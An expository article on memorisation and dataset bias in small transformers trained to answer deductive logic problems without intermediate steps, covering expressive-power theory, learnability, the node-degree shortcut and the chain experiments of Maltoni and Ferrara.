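# Memorisation and dataset bias in small transformers trained on logic tasks without intermediate steps

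## Deductive tasks and answer-only training

A deductive task gives some facts and if-then rules and asks whether a further statement follows from them. Ordinary computer programs solve such tasks without error by applying the rules until they derive the statement or can derive nothing new. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, can also learn to produce the answers from a large set of problems labelled with the right answers. In answer-only training, the network reads the problem and outputs "true" or "false" without intermediate steps. High accuracy is then easy to misread, because the network may carry out something like the deduction internally, but it may also have memorised its training problems or rely on some countable property of a problem, such as the number of rules, that tends to go with one of the two answers.

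### Facts, rules and queries

Most of the problems consist of definite clauses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, define a definite clause as a rule of the form

A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → B,

where each letter stands for a statement that is either true or false and ∧ means "and". The rule has any number of conditions but exactly one conclusion. A fact is the special case with no conditions. (Several studies call these rules Horn clauses, strictly a slightly wider class that also admits clauses without a conclusion.) A complete problem has four parts: the facts, the rules, a query, which is the single statement in question, and a label, which is the correct answer. The label is "true" if the query is itself a fact, or if it is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are all provable in turn.

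Take a problem with the facts A and B and these five rules:

1. A → C
2. B ∧ C → D
3. D → E
4. F → G
5. E ∧ G → H

Forward chaining solves it in rounds. At the start, only rule 1 has all its conditions met, so the first round adds C. Rule 2 then applies and adds D, and in the third round rule 3 adds E. The fourth round adds nothing, because rule 4 needs F, which is neither a fact nor the conclusion of any rule, and rule 5 needs G, which only rule 4 could supply. The procedure halts with A, B, C, D and E, so the query E is labelled "true" and the query H "false". Since every round but the last adds at least one statement from a finite list, the procedure always stops, and does so quickly. Zhang and colleagues restrict themselves to definite clauses because reasoning in full propositional logic is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in all cases.

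In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020), the label "false" means only "not derivable". One of the problems, which are written in simple English, states that Bob is big and round and that anyone young and round is kind. Nothing shows that Bob is young, so "Bob is kind" gets the label "false", though it could be true. Logicians call this convention the closed-world assumption. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) uses a version of the same problems without the assumption, which needs the three labels yes, no and unknown. The number of labels affects how to read the scores, since blind guessing scores 50% on a balanced set with two labels and only a third with three.

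Reasoning depth measures how hard a problem is. For a provable query, it is the number of successive rule applications in the shallowest proof, so E has depth 3 and the facts A and B have depth 0. An unprovable query has no proof, and studies measure its depth in different ways. Clark and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, trace backwards from the query and take the shallowest branch that fails. In the example, H needs G and G needs F, where the search ends, so H has depth 2. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (Maltoni and Ferrara, 2026) uses a task that asks whether a chain of implications links two letters, and counts forwards from the start of the chain until it breaks. Counting forwards in the example gives a depth of 3, for the steps to C, D and E. Accuracy figures "at depth 3" from different studies therefore do not measure quite the same thing when the answer is "false".

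### What the networks are

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A transformer first splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Maltoni and Ferrara need only 28 symbols for their chain task, while a general English model has tens of thousands of words and word fragments. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector.

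The central operation in a layer is attention, which moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the network computes a query, a key and a value (this "query" has nothing to do with the query of a logic problem). It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. In matrix form,

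Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V,

where dₖ is the length of the key vectors and softmax is the function that turns the match scores into weights. In a logic problem, attention could let the position that holds the condition D of "D → E" look up whether D appears elsewhere as a fact. Most transformers follow attention with a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. The designer fixes the number of layers in advance, and with it the number of successive look-ups that can take place before the first output token.

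The original transformer had two halves: an encoder, in which every position can attend to every other, and a decoder, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Later models mostly keep one half. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is an encoder. It places a special token in front of the text, and a small output layer turns the final vector at that token into a label, so one pass through the network gives one answer. GPT models are decoders. A decoder predicts the next token, appends it to the text and runs again, so it can write out intermediate deductions, known as written steps or a chain of thought, and use them as input for later tokens. It can also give its answer immediately, as a single 1 or 0.

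The small transformers covered here range from a two-layer decoder with 144,384 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, some 760 times as many. Maltoni and Ferrara trained the two-layer decoder and a six-layer one with about 1.2 million parameters, both starting from random parameters. BERT-base, by contrast, is pretrained on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia before it is trained on logic problems. Clark and colleagues mainly used RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT that lies somewhat above this range, but work on smaller networks has followed their way of generating problems.

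### Why the problems are synthetic

Nearly all of this research uses program-generated problems. Clark and colleagues, for example, draw facts and rules at random, derive everything that follows by exhaustive forward inference, choose queries from both the derived and the underivable statements, and use templates to turn the result into English. A formal reasoner supplies the labels, so they are correct by construction. In data that people have written and annotated, an apparent error by the network can instead be caused by a wrong label.

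The generator also makes prior knowledge useless. Clark and colleagues contrast their data with earlier collections of natural text, in which a model needed background knowledge as well as rules and could presumably make some progress with the knowledge alone. In SimpleLogic, the problem set of Zhang and colleagues, the statements are adjectives picked by a program from a list of 150 without regard to meaning, so knowing what "happy" means does not help a model decide whether "happy" follows from "complicated".

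The supply of problems is also practically unlimited. Maltoni and Ferrara calculate that their generator can produce about 469 billion different negative examples, those in which the query does not follow. Their larger training set for this task held 150,000 problems, positive and negative together, so a network that has only memorised the set will almost never see one of those problems again. The drawback is that if the program builds its "true" problems slightly differently from its "false" ones, the data will contain that difference and a network can find it.

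### Training without steps and answering without steps

In answer-only training, the training target is just the final answer. A direct answer is one that a model gives at test time without first writing any steps, however it was trained. The two often occur together, and many comparisons change both at once. Pengmei, Mavromatis and Shen (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, trained some transformers to produce only final answers and others to write a chain of thought before answering. If the second group does better, it may have learned more from the steps during training, or writing the steps may help it work out the answer during the test.

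Experiments on multiplication have tested models that see intermediate steps in training but do not produce them at test time. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), a student network learns to work from an imitation of the internal vectors of a teacher that writes the steps. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) uses a simpler method. A network is first trained to write all the steps of a long multiplication. The step tokens are then deleted from the training target, a few at a time from the front, and training continues after each deletion until only the answer remains. The paper compares GPT-2 Small, a decoder with 117 million parameters, trained this way with the same network trained in the two usual ways. The figures are the share of products that the network got exactly right.

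| Training target | Output at test time | 4-digit × 4-digit | 9-digit × 9-digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Answer only | 29% | 0% |
| Steps, then gradually fewer | Answer only | 100% | 99% |
| Steps and answer | Steps and answer | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows have the same network and the same kind of output, and differ only in training. The failure in the first row therefore shows that answer-only training did not teach GPT-2 Small to multiply without written steps, not that the network lacks the capacity to do so. Multiplication is not deduction, and gradual removal does not always work this well. On school mathematics problems in words, the same network reached 13% with answer-only training, 30% with gradual removal and 41% with written steps. Still, the multiplication result counts against concluding from a failure of answer-only training that small transformers cannot deduce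 without written steps.

A large general-purpose model can also answer directly when a user tells it to skip the working, but its training included plenty of worked reasoning. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) reports attempts to read the intermediate results of arithmetic problems from a model's layers. When the model was only told to answer directly, the first and last results could be read, but the ones in between hardly at all. In a model trained specifically to answer directly, the results appeared one after another across the layers. Evidence about models told to answer directly therefore can't be assumed to apply to models trained to do so, or vice versa.

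### Two ways to score without deducing

Memorisation here means answering the training examples correctly but scoring near chance on new examples from the same source. A statistical feature is a property of a problem that correlates with the label but does not logically determine it. Eight tiny problems, each with the single fact A and the query D, are enough to show the difference.

| No. | Where it occurs | Rules | Label |
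|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training | A → B, B → D, C → E | True |
| 2 | Training | A → C, C → D, B → E | True |
| 3 | Training | A → B, C → D | False |
| 4 | Training | A → E, B → D | False |
| 5 | New, same generator | A → E, E → D, B → C | True |
| 6 | New, same generator | A → C, E → D | False |
| 7 | New, other generator | A → B, B → D | True |
| 8 | New, other generator | A → B, B → E, C → D | False |

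The generator behind problems 1 to 6 is flawed because it gives true problems three rules and false ones two. One procedure for answering such problems looks up the problem in a stored list and guesses if it is not there. Another answers "true" whenever it counts three rules, and a third does forward chaining.

| Procedure | Problems 1–4 | Problems 5–6 | Problems 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored list | 100% | 50% on average | 50% on average |
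| Counting rules | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Forward chaining | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Problems 5 and 6 form an in-distribution test, because they are new but sampled in the same way as the training data. This test can detect reliance on the stored list, but not reliance on counting. Only problems 7 and 8 distinguish counting from deduction. They form a transfer test, which keeps the same rules of logic but uses a different sampling method. Counting scores 0% on them because the second generator happens to reverse the correlation. If the generator had only removed the correlation, counting would have scored about 50%. Problems 3 and 7 also form a minimal pair, meaning two nearly identical problems with opposite answers. They differ in a single letter.

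The second failure is generally called shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In the paper's toy experiment, a simple network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to chance once the positions varied, because it had learned location rather than shape. Either feature was enough to classify the training pictures. Similarly, problems 1 to 4 fit "three rules means true" and "five different letters means true" as well as they fit forward chaining.

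The intended solution is easier to specify for deduction than for image recognition. Geirhos and colleagues remark that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder and, for complex problems, mostly impossible to write down. For problems made of definite clauses, it is forward chaining, whichever program generates them. A network whose accuracy collapses on problems from a different generator cannot have learned forward chaining in full, though it may have learned it for some problems, such as shallow ones, and guess at the rest. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the network may be relying on some other statistical feature that both generators share.

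The flaw in the toy example is a generator bias, a statistical feature that the program put into the data and that a more careful program would avoid. Other statistical features come from logic itself. Adding a rule to a problem can never make a provable query unprovable, so problems with many rules are more likely to have the label "true". Zhang and colleagues expect this correlation in any dataset not deliberately constructed to lack it.

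To find out which procedure a trained network follows, researchers have proved what a transformer of a given depth can compute, trained the same networks with and without written steps, and tested them on problems from other generators. They have also traced the computation inside trained networks, and changed the training data or the training target to see whether the network then uses deduction instead of the shortcut.

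## What a transformer can compute in one pass, and what training finds

A transformer may fail at deduction because no setting of its parameters solves the task, which is a limit of expressive power, or because training does not find a setting that does, which is a problem of learnability. Suitable parameters do exist for a network with a dozen layers and problems of half a dozen steps, so a failure in that case must come from training.

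### Forward chaining with hand-set weights

Zhang and colleagues prove, by writing out the weights, that a BERT with n layers can solve every problem in their SimpleLogic set that needs at most n − 2 steps of reasoning. In their construction, the first layer parses the text, each middle layer performs one round of forward chaining, and the last layer reads out the answer.

SimpleLogic allows at most three conditions per rule, so the parsing layer turns each rule into a vector with four segments of 64 numbers, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. Most of each segment is a signature, a random vector that identifies the statement. The last number in the segment is a truth value, which is 1 if the network has proved the statement so far and 0 if not. A dummy condition that is always true fills any empty slot. A fact P becomes the rule "True → P", and the query Q becomes "Q → Q",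 which is stored at the special token in front of the text.

In each reasoning layer, three attention heads handle one condition each. A head compares the signature of its condition with the conclusions of all the rules and copies the truth value of the best match. The match score is at most ¾β for a different statement, about β for the same statement while it is unproved, and about 1¼β once some rule has proved it. If the constant β is large enough, softmax puts nearly all the weight on the best match. The copied value is then at least 0.8 for a proved condition and at most 0.2 for an unproved one. The feed-forward network adds up the three values to a sum s and sets the truth value of the conclusion to

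10 · [ReLU(s − 2.3) − ReLU(s − 2.4)],

where ReLU replaces a negative number with zero. Three proved conditions make s at least 2.4, and the result is 1. If even one condition is missing, s is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. The formula is thus an exact "and".

In the earlier example with the facts A and B and the query E, the rule "E → E" copies the 1 to the front token once E is proved, and the output layer reads it there. Zhang and colleagues programmed these weights into the architecture of BERT-base, and the resulting model solved all problems up to depth 10. SimpleLogic stops at depth 6, so a lack of layers cannot explain why a trained BERT-base performs poorly on SimpleLogic problems from a generator it wasn't trained on.

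### Following a chain by doubling

A transformer can do better than one step per layer if every rule has a single condition. Take the fact S0, the rules S0 → S1, S1 → S2 and so on up to S7 → S8, and the query S8. Forward chaining needs eight rounds. Suppose instead that each statement has a pointer to an earlier statement that implies it, and that every round replaces each pointer with the pointer of the statement it leads to.

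| | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | S6 | S7 | S8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | S0 | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | S6 | S7 |
| Round 1 | S0 | S0 | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | S6 |
| Round 2 | S0 | S0 | S0 | S0 | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
| Round 3 | S0 | S0 | S0 | S0 | S0 | S0 | S0 | S0 |

Each pointer spans one link at first, and each round doubles that span. After three rounds, S8 points to S0, and S0 is a fact. A chain of 1,024 links takes only ten rounds. Attention suits this procedure because every position can look up its target at the same time, wherever the target is in the text.

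When a statement can follow from several others, the statements are the vertices of a graph, the rules are its edges, and the task is to find out whether a path connects two vertices. Doubling still works, but each vertex now has to keep track of a set of others. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that a transformer can decide whether a graph is connected using a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the input size. Graph neural networks, which pass messages only along the edges, need far more layers for the same task. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) obtain logarithmic depth by repeating a single block of layers as often as the input requires. With their construction, a 32-layer transformer could handle graphs of about a hundred vertices, and an 80-layer transformer could handle graphs of about two billion.

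*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact limit on how far apart two vertices can be for a simplified transformer to detect that they are connected. Each layer of this network appends its output to the vectors instead of adding it. The input is the adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 wherever an edge joins two vertices and a 1 for each vertex with itself. An entry of Aᵏ is positive exactly when a path of at most k edges joins the two vertices. An attention layer multiplies three copies of its input together, which triples the range, so L layers reach a distance of 3ᴸ. The paper also proves that, for any choice of non-negative weights, the network fails on some graph with a longest distance of 3ᴸ + 1.

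### Rules with several conditions

Merging two single-condition rules, such as A → B and B → C, gives A → C, which is no longer than either. Merging rules with more than one condition can give a longer rule. For example, A ∧ B → C and C ∧ D → E give A ∧ B ∧ D → E, and further merging keeps adding conditions. A rule with two conditions behaves like an "and" gate in a circuit, and two rules with the same conclusion behave like an "or" gate. A set of definite clauses can therefore encode a large circuit in which each gate depends on the outputs of the gates before it.

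P is the class of problems that an ordinary program can solve in time bounded by some power of the input length. Deduction with definite clauses is P-complete, which means that it is in P and every other problem in P translates into it efficiently. By contrast, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no written steps falls within TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve when majority gates are allowed. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, places essentially all known results for transformers without written steps inside this class.

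Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can solve definite-clause problems of every size, whatever its width or weights. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists the satisfiability of Horn clauses, which is the same problem in another form, among the tasks such a transformer cannot solve. Under a similar conjecture, a fixed-depth transformer also cannot find paths in directed graphs of every size. A logarithmic number of layers is enough for path-finding, but no comparable solution is known for definite clauses, and few expect one.

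### What written steps add

A decoder that writes intermediate tokens runs again for each one, so it is no longer limited by its number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal work out how much more this lets it compute for an input of length n.

| Number of written steps | Consequence for expressive power |
|---|---|
| None | Stays within TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little gain; directed path-finding remains out of reach |
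| About n | Can simulate every finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one by one and keeps one of finitely many states |
| About n² | Can find paths in directed graphs |
| Any power of n | Solves exactly the problems in P, including definite clauses |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. Each written token records one step of the machine, and the transformer recovers the contents of the machine's memory by attending to earlier tokens. The proof relies on a slightly modified transformer whose attention splits its weight evenly among the best matches and ignores everything else. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* reaches a related result using circuits. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*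 that, by this result, two layers and polynomially many written steps are enough to evaluate any circuit of polynomial size.

When the network writes out the steps of forward chaining in the same example, it produces C, then D, then E. For each new token, it only needs to find a rule whose conditions already appear in the text. A deeper problem then requires a longer output instead of more layers.

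### What the theorems leave open for five-step problems

The negative results apply to inputs that grow without limit, so they do not rule out solving a problem with 30 statements and a five-step proof. The hand-built BERT solves every such problem in SimpleLogic. The results also concern only whether a network can solve a task perfectly. A network that errs on one problem in a million fails by this standard, and the theorems do not distinguish it from one that errs on half. The P-completeness of deduction therefore does not explain why a 12-layer network fails at depth 5.

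Depth can matter even at this scale for networks with only two or three layers. Ye and colleagues trained their simplified architecture on random graphs. With two layers, its accuracy was 99% or more only for pairs up to 9 edges apart, and with three layers only up to 27, as the bound of 3ᴸ predicts. A two-layer network that fails on a chain of twelve may have too few layers. The exact bound supports this explanation for one architecture and one task, whereas membership of TC⁰ would not support it for any.

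### What gradient descent can pick up

Training begins from random parameters and changes them in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error on a batch of examples. For these steps to lead anywhere, something fairly simple in the input has to correlate with the label. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, turn this idea into a measure called the globality degree. It is the smallest number k of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, carry a usable amount of information about the label. In symbols, one looks for the smallest set S of positions with

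I(X[S], P̂; Y) ≥ 1/nᶜ for some constant c,

where X[S] stands for the tokens at those positions, P̂ for the token counts, Y for the label and I for mutual information, which is zero if the label is independent of the rest. The paper's conjecture is that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to beat guessing on a task if and only if its globality degree stays constant as the input grows.

To test this, Abbe and colleagues designed a task with no simple clue. The input lists the edges of a graph with 2n vertices. The graph is either one cycle of length 2n, with the two queried vertices n edges apart, or two separate cycles of length n, with one queried vertex in each. Every vertex has the same number of links in both cases, and any n − 1 edges have the same distribution in both, so the globality degree is at least n. Following a path of seven edges takes three rounds by doubling. A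 GPT-2-style network with 10 million parameters nevertheless failed to learn the task for n = 7 or more within 100,000 training iterations of 512 fresh examples each, over 51 million in all. The training needed by networks with 25 and 85 million parameters also rose steeply as n grew.

The proof establishes only the negative half of the conjecture, for a variant of the task with one cycle or three, and assumes random initial weights, attention in both directions and limits on the precision of the gradient. Within those limits it is strong, because it holds even if the network trains on the average over all possible examples, so more data would not help. The idea is that many relabelled versions of the task look alike to an untrained network, but their correct answers are almost uncorrelated, so the gradient carries almost no information about which version is correct.

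The barrier comes from the training distribution rather than the logical task itself. When Abbe and colleagues mixed cycles of sizes 2 to 7 in training, the network began to learn size 7 within the first 30,000 iterations, because the small cycles have a low globality degree and gave training a place to start. Most deduction datasets, including SimpleLogic, also mix easy and hard problems, so training on them usually gets started. But the simple correlation it starts from may have nothing to do with a proof.

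### The node-degree shortcut

Random graphs provide such a correlation. Abbe and colleagues generated directed graphs with 24 vertices and 24 edges and asked whether a path led from one vertex to another. Half the examples had no path. In the other half, the shortest path had one, two, three or four edges, in equal shares. A transformer trained on these examples reached about 80% accuracy on new ones. It got every connected pair right but only about 60% of the unconnected pairs.

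A much simpler procedure gives nearly the same result. It answers "not connected" if no edge leaves the first vertex or no edge enters the second, and "connected" otherwise. It is always right on connected pairs, since a path must leave the first vertex and enter the second, and it scores about 82% overall without following any path. Almost every time the trained network answered "not connected", the first vertex had no outgoing edge or the second had no incoming edge. In terms of logic, the network had mostly learned to check whether the starting statement appears anywhere as a condition and whether the query appears anywhere as a conclusion.

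Abbe and colleagues then removed the clue by placing the two queried vertices either in one small cycle or in two separate ones, so that every vertex had one incoming and one outgoing edge. The network now answered "connected" every time and scored 50%, even when the path was only two edges long. This is unusually good evidence of a shortcut because the researchers identified the rule, compared it with the network's individual answers, and showed that the performance disappeared without the clue.

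Ye and colleagues found the same kind of failure in networks that could demonstrably have done better. They trained two-layer transformers on random undirected graphs with 20 vertices, and the networks classified nearly every pair of vertices correctly on new graphs of this kind. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices each, the networks made at least one error on almost every graph. Two layers can handle these chains in the simplified architecture, because no path in them is longer than nine edges.

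Their explanation assumes a symmetry under which the weights of the simplified network split into two parts. One computes powers of the adjacency matrix, and the other predicts a connection whenever both vertices have many links. If a training graph contains a connected pair too far apart for the number of layers, the first part gets that pair wrong, and training can reduce the error only by strengthening the second. Graphs within the network's range have the opposite effect, because the matrix powers are always right for them and counting links only adds mistakes. The proportion of graphs beyond that range therefore determines which part dominates. Keeping those graphs out of training made both the simplified and the standard transformers learn the exact algorithm.

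This account does not obviously explain the result with directed graphs. Connected pairs in those graphs were at most four edges apart, which two layers would cover by Ye and colleagues' count, yet the network still learned to count links. The experiments differ in ways that could matter. Ye and colleagues supply the adjacency matrix and train on the labels of all pairs in a graph at once, 400 for a graph with 20 vertices. Abbe and colleagues supply a list of edges as text and one label per graph, which is closer to how networks receive logic problems. Limiting problems to distances the layers can cover may well be necessary for learning the algorithm from text, but it is unlikely to be sufficient.

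### Two meanings of "shortcut"

Counting links is a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues, a rule that works only as long as a correlation holds. Theorists also use the word in a different sense, for a way to compute a result in fewer sequential steps. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) examines networks that predict the state of a finite automaton after T input symbols. The obvious method updates the state T times. The paper proves that a transformer can replace these updates with far fewer layers of parallel computation, in some cases a number that does not depend on T. In its experiments, training by gradient descent produced such solutions.

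A shortcut of this second kind is an exact algorithm that does not work step by step. Following a chain by doubling is another example. It skips most of the intermediate conclusions that forward chaining would produce in order, but its answer is correct for every chain within its range. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) mentions both kinds of shortcut together as ways in which networks bypass sequential execution. Judging a network requires distinguishing them, because a trained transformer whose layers show no trace of the third intermediate conclusion may be either guessing from a statistical feature or deducing in parallel. A transfer test on data where that feature no longer correlates with the answer can show which it is doing.

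### Learning with written steps

Written steps affect what a transformer can learn differently from what it can express, and the parity task separates the two effects. The input is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones among k particular positions, which are not given to the network, is odd or even. Any k − 1 of those bits give no information about the label, so the globality degree is k. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that any finite-precision gradient-based method needs many iterations if it is trained only on the final label. If the training target also includes the parities of smaller groups of bits, and each step receives the correct earlier steps as input, a one-layer transformer learns the task in a single gradient update.

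Parity lies within TC⁰, so a transformer of fixed depth can in principle compute it directly. The gain that Kim and Suzuki prove is therefore entirely a gain in learning. Abbe and colleagues explain it with their measure, globality degree. If the network writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each new token depends on only two earlier ones, and the degree drops from k to 2. For the cycle task, writing out the path vertex by vertex lowers the degree to 3, and a transformer trained this way learned the task easily.

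Allowing a network to produce intermediate tokens does not by itself make the task learnable. Abbe and colleagues show that their negative theorem still holds when the network receives no training signal about what those tokens should contain. On this theory, a correct target for each step makes the task learnable. This fits the multiplication experiment of Deng and colleagues, in which GPT-2 Small learned to answer directly after training on steps that were later removed. It also makes sense of the approach of Vompa and Tammet, who train a network on direct answers and written steps together to improve the direct answers.

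Until recently, proofs that gradient descent succeeds with written steps covered only tasks like parity, which in principle can be computed without them. Huang and colleagues extend these proofs by showing that a one-layer transformer can learn to track a state through a series of operations, including a version of the task that lies outside TC⁰ if a standard conjecture holds. How well the transformer handles series longer than those it was trained on depends on the operations. If they resemble turning a dial by given amounts, it can handle much longer series. If they resemble repeated shuffles of five cards, where the task is to track one card's position, it manages only a fixed multiple of the training length. Many different shuffles send the card to the same place, which makes it harder for attention to concentrate on the relevant one.

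Training on steps can also produce its own kind of overfitting. In one experiment by Abbe and colleagues, the written path was always 6 vertices long in training and 12 in the test. The network was perfect on the training distribution but failed on the longer paths. It succeeded once they changed the format so that each step could depend only on the problem and the previous step.

Larger networks that write out steps do not always outperform those that answer directly when tested on proofs longer than those in training. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) fine-tuned pretrained language models on propositional logic, some with full proofs and others with only the final label, and tested both on statements with longer proofs. The models that wrote proofs did better on broad families of statements with comparatively short proofs. The direct models did better on a narrow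 family with very long proofs, based on the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole). Their lead was as much as 50 percentage points for a model with 7 billion parameters. Many of the proof-writing models' errors came from never finishing the proof. Scoring used only the final label, so the direct models' lead does not show that they had learned a method of deduction. In such a narrow family, they could have predicted many labels from a statistical feature of the statements.

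## The same task trained with and without written steps

In *Toward Mechanistic Explanation of Deductive Reasoning in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) trained small decoders from scratch on chains of at most five implications. A two-layer network learned the task from about 3,000 examples when the training target contained written steps. A network with eight times as many parameters, trained to produce only the answer, fitted 150,000 examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. Their revised 2026 article adds a second task, on trees, and describes two flaws in generated data that let answer-only networks score well without following a chain.

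### Five implications and a query

Each problem in the first task lists five rules with one condition each, in shuffled order, followed by a query that is itself an implication. The letters come from the first 20 of the alphabet. One example has the rules

E → F, C → K, B → C, A → B, D → E

and the query A → F, which asks whether F follows once A is given. From A the rules lead to B, then C, then K, and there the chain stops, because no rule has K as its condition. The label is "false". With the query A → K it would be "true", so the two versions form a minimal pair.

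The generator makes a negative example in four steps:

1. It draws seven different letters in order and links the first six into a chain of five rules.
2. It takes the first and the sixth letter as the query.
3. It picks one of the five rules and replaces either its condition or its conclusion with the seventh letter, which breaks the chain.
4. It shuffles the rules.

In the example above, K has replaced D in the rule C → D. There are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 × 15 × 14 = 390,700,800 ways to draw the letters, 5 × 2 = 10 ways to break the chain and 5! = 120 ways to order the rules. Multiplying these gives 468,840,960,000 negative examples, which matches the figure of about 469 billion that Maltoni and Ferrara give.

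This figure counts the ways to run the generator, some of which produce the same problem. A break always leaves two pieces, one that starts at the first letter of the query and one that ends at the last. For example, replacing the conclusion of the second rule leaves pieces of two and three rules, and so does replacing the condition of the third. The ten breaks give only six different splits, which reduces the number of distinct negative examples to about 281 billion. The article does not make this correction, but its argument does not depend on it.

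The generator turns a negative example into a positive one by moving the end of the query to the letter where the first piece stops. The network therefore has to decide whether two letters are the ends of the same chain or of different chains. This is close to the cycle task of Abbe and colleagues, in which two vertices lie either on one large cycle or on two separate ones.

### Learning with written steps

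With written steps, the target lists the rules in the order the chain uses them, until the chain reaches the end of the query or breaks. Blanks pad the list to five places, and a 1 or a 0 then gives the verdict. For the example with the query A → F, the network must write A → B, B → C, C → K, two blanks and a 0. Maltoni and Ferrara count an output as correct only if every character is right, so a correct guess at the verdict is not enough.

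They simplified the network as far as they could, down to two layers with one attention head each and no feed-forward networks. The dataset had 4,096 examples, half positive and half negative. They trained the network on 3,072 and held back the other 1,024. It reached nearly 100% accuracy on both sets within a few hundred epochs (passes through the training set).

Across different training sets and random starting weights, about 20% of the small network's runs with written steps converged within 250 epochs. With the full architecture of six layers, eight heads per layer and feed-forward networks, 80% did. Maltoni and Ferrara wanted to analyse a few networks that had learned the task, so the success rate mattered little to them. It matters more for judging the answer-only runs, because most of the small network's runs had not converged by epoch 250 even with written steps.

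The networks that converged follow the chain with induction heads. An induction head is an attention circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of a token and copies what followed it. For example, suppose the network has just written "A →". The first layer has already copied the condition of each rule in the prompt to the position of its conclusion, so the position that holds B in "A → B" also carries A. The second layer finds the position that carries A and copies B to the output, which completes the rule. A similar search then finds B among the conditions of the given rules and copies it as the start of the next rule. For the verdict, the network checks whether the last letter of the query appears among the conclusions it has written.

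Maltoni and Ferrara tested this account on 4,096 new examples. When the network completes a rule, an average of 99.2% of the relevant attention goes to the one position the account predicts. When it looks for the next rule, the average is 99.8%. They did not alter parts of the network to see whether the output changed, which would have given stronger evidence. But only the network's two attention heads move or combine information, so a different procedure is unlikely to explain these results.

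The network learned the parts of the procedure at different times. In one run, the induction heads were in place by epoch 30 but worked well only on the first rules of a chain. By epoch 50 the network wrote the whole chain correctly every time, but its verdict was right in only 54.7% of cases. It learned to give the verdict around epoch 65, although the verdict is a single character and the finished chain was already available to it. In answer-only training, that character is the only output the network is trained to produce.

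### Learning from the answer alone

For answer-only training, Maltoni and Ferrara replaced the chain in the target with a single 1 or 0. They went back to six layers with eight heads and feed-forward networks, kept vectors of 128 numbers, and raised the number of training examples from about 4,000 to 150,000. Accuracy came close to 100% on the training examples but stayed near 50% on new ones, which shows that the model had memorised the training examples.

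A lack of layers cannot be the reason. Maltoni and Ferrara point out that a six-layer network could follow one rule per layer at the last token's position, which is enough for five rules even without a parallel shortcut.

A network of this size can easily store the answers, however. The label of a balanced problem with two possible answers carries one bit, so 150,000 labels amount to 150,000 bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated storage capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* by training GPT-style networks on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, and enlarging the dataset until the amount of stored information stopped rising. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, this network's roughly 1.2 million parameters could hold about 4.3 million bits, 29 times what the labels need.

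That estimate is probably too high here, because Morris and colleagues' networks stored whole strings rather than one label per input. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how much random-label data small two-layer decoders could store and found about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, the network's capacity is 0.94 million bits, more than six times the requirement. The training set would need nearly a million problems before its labels exceeded that capacity. Both studies used different inputs and label sets from the chain task, so the figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude, but the margin is wide enough to allow for that.

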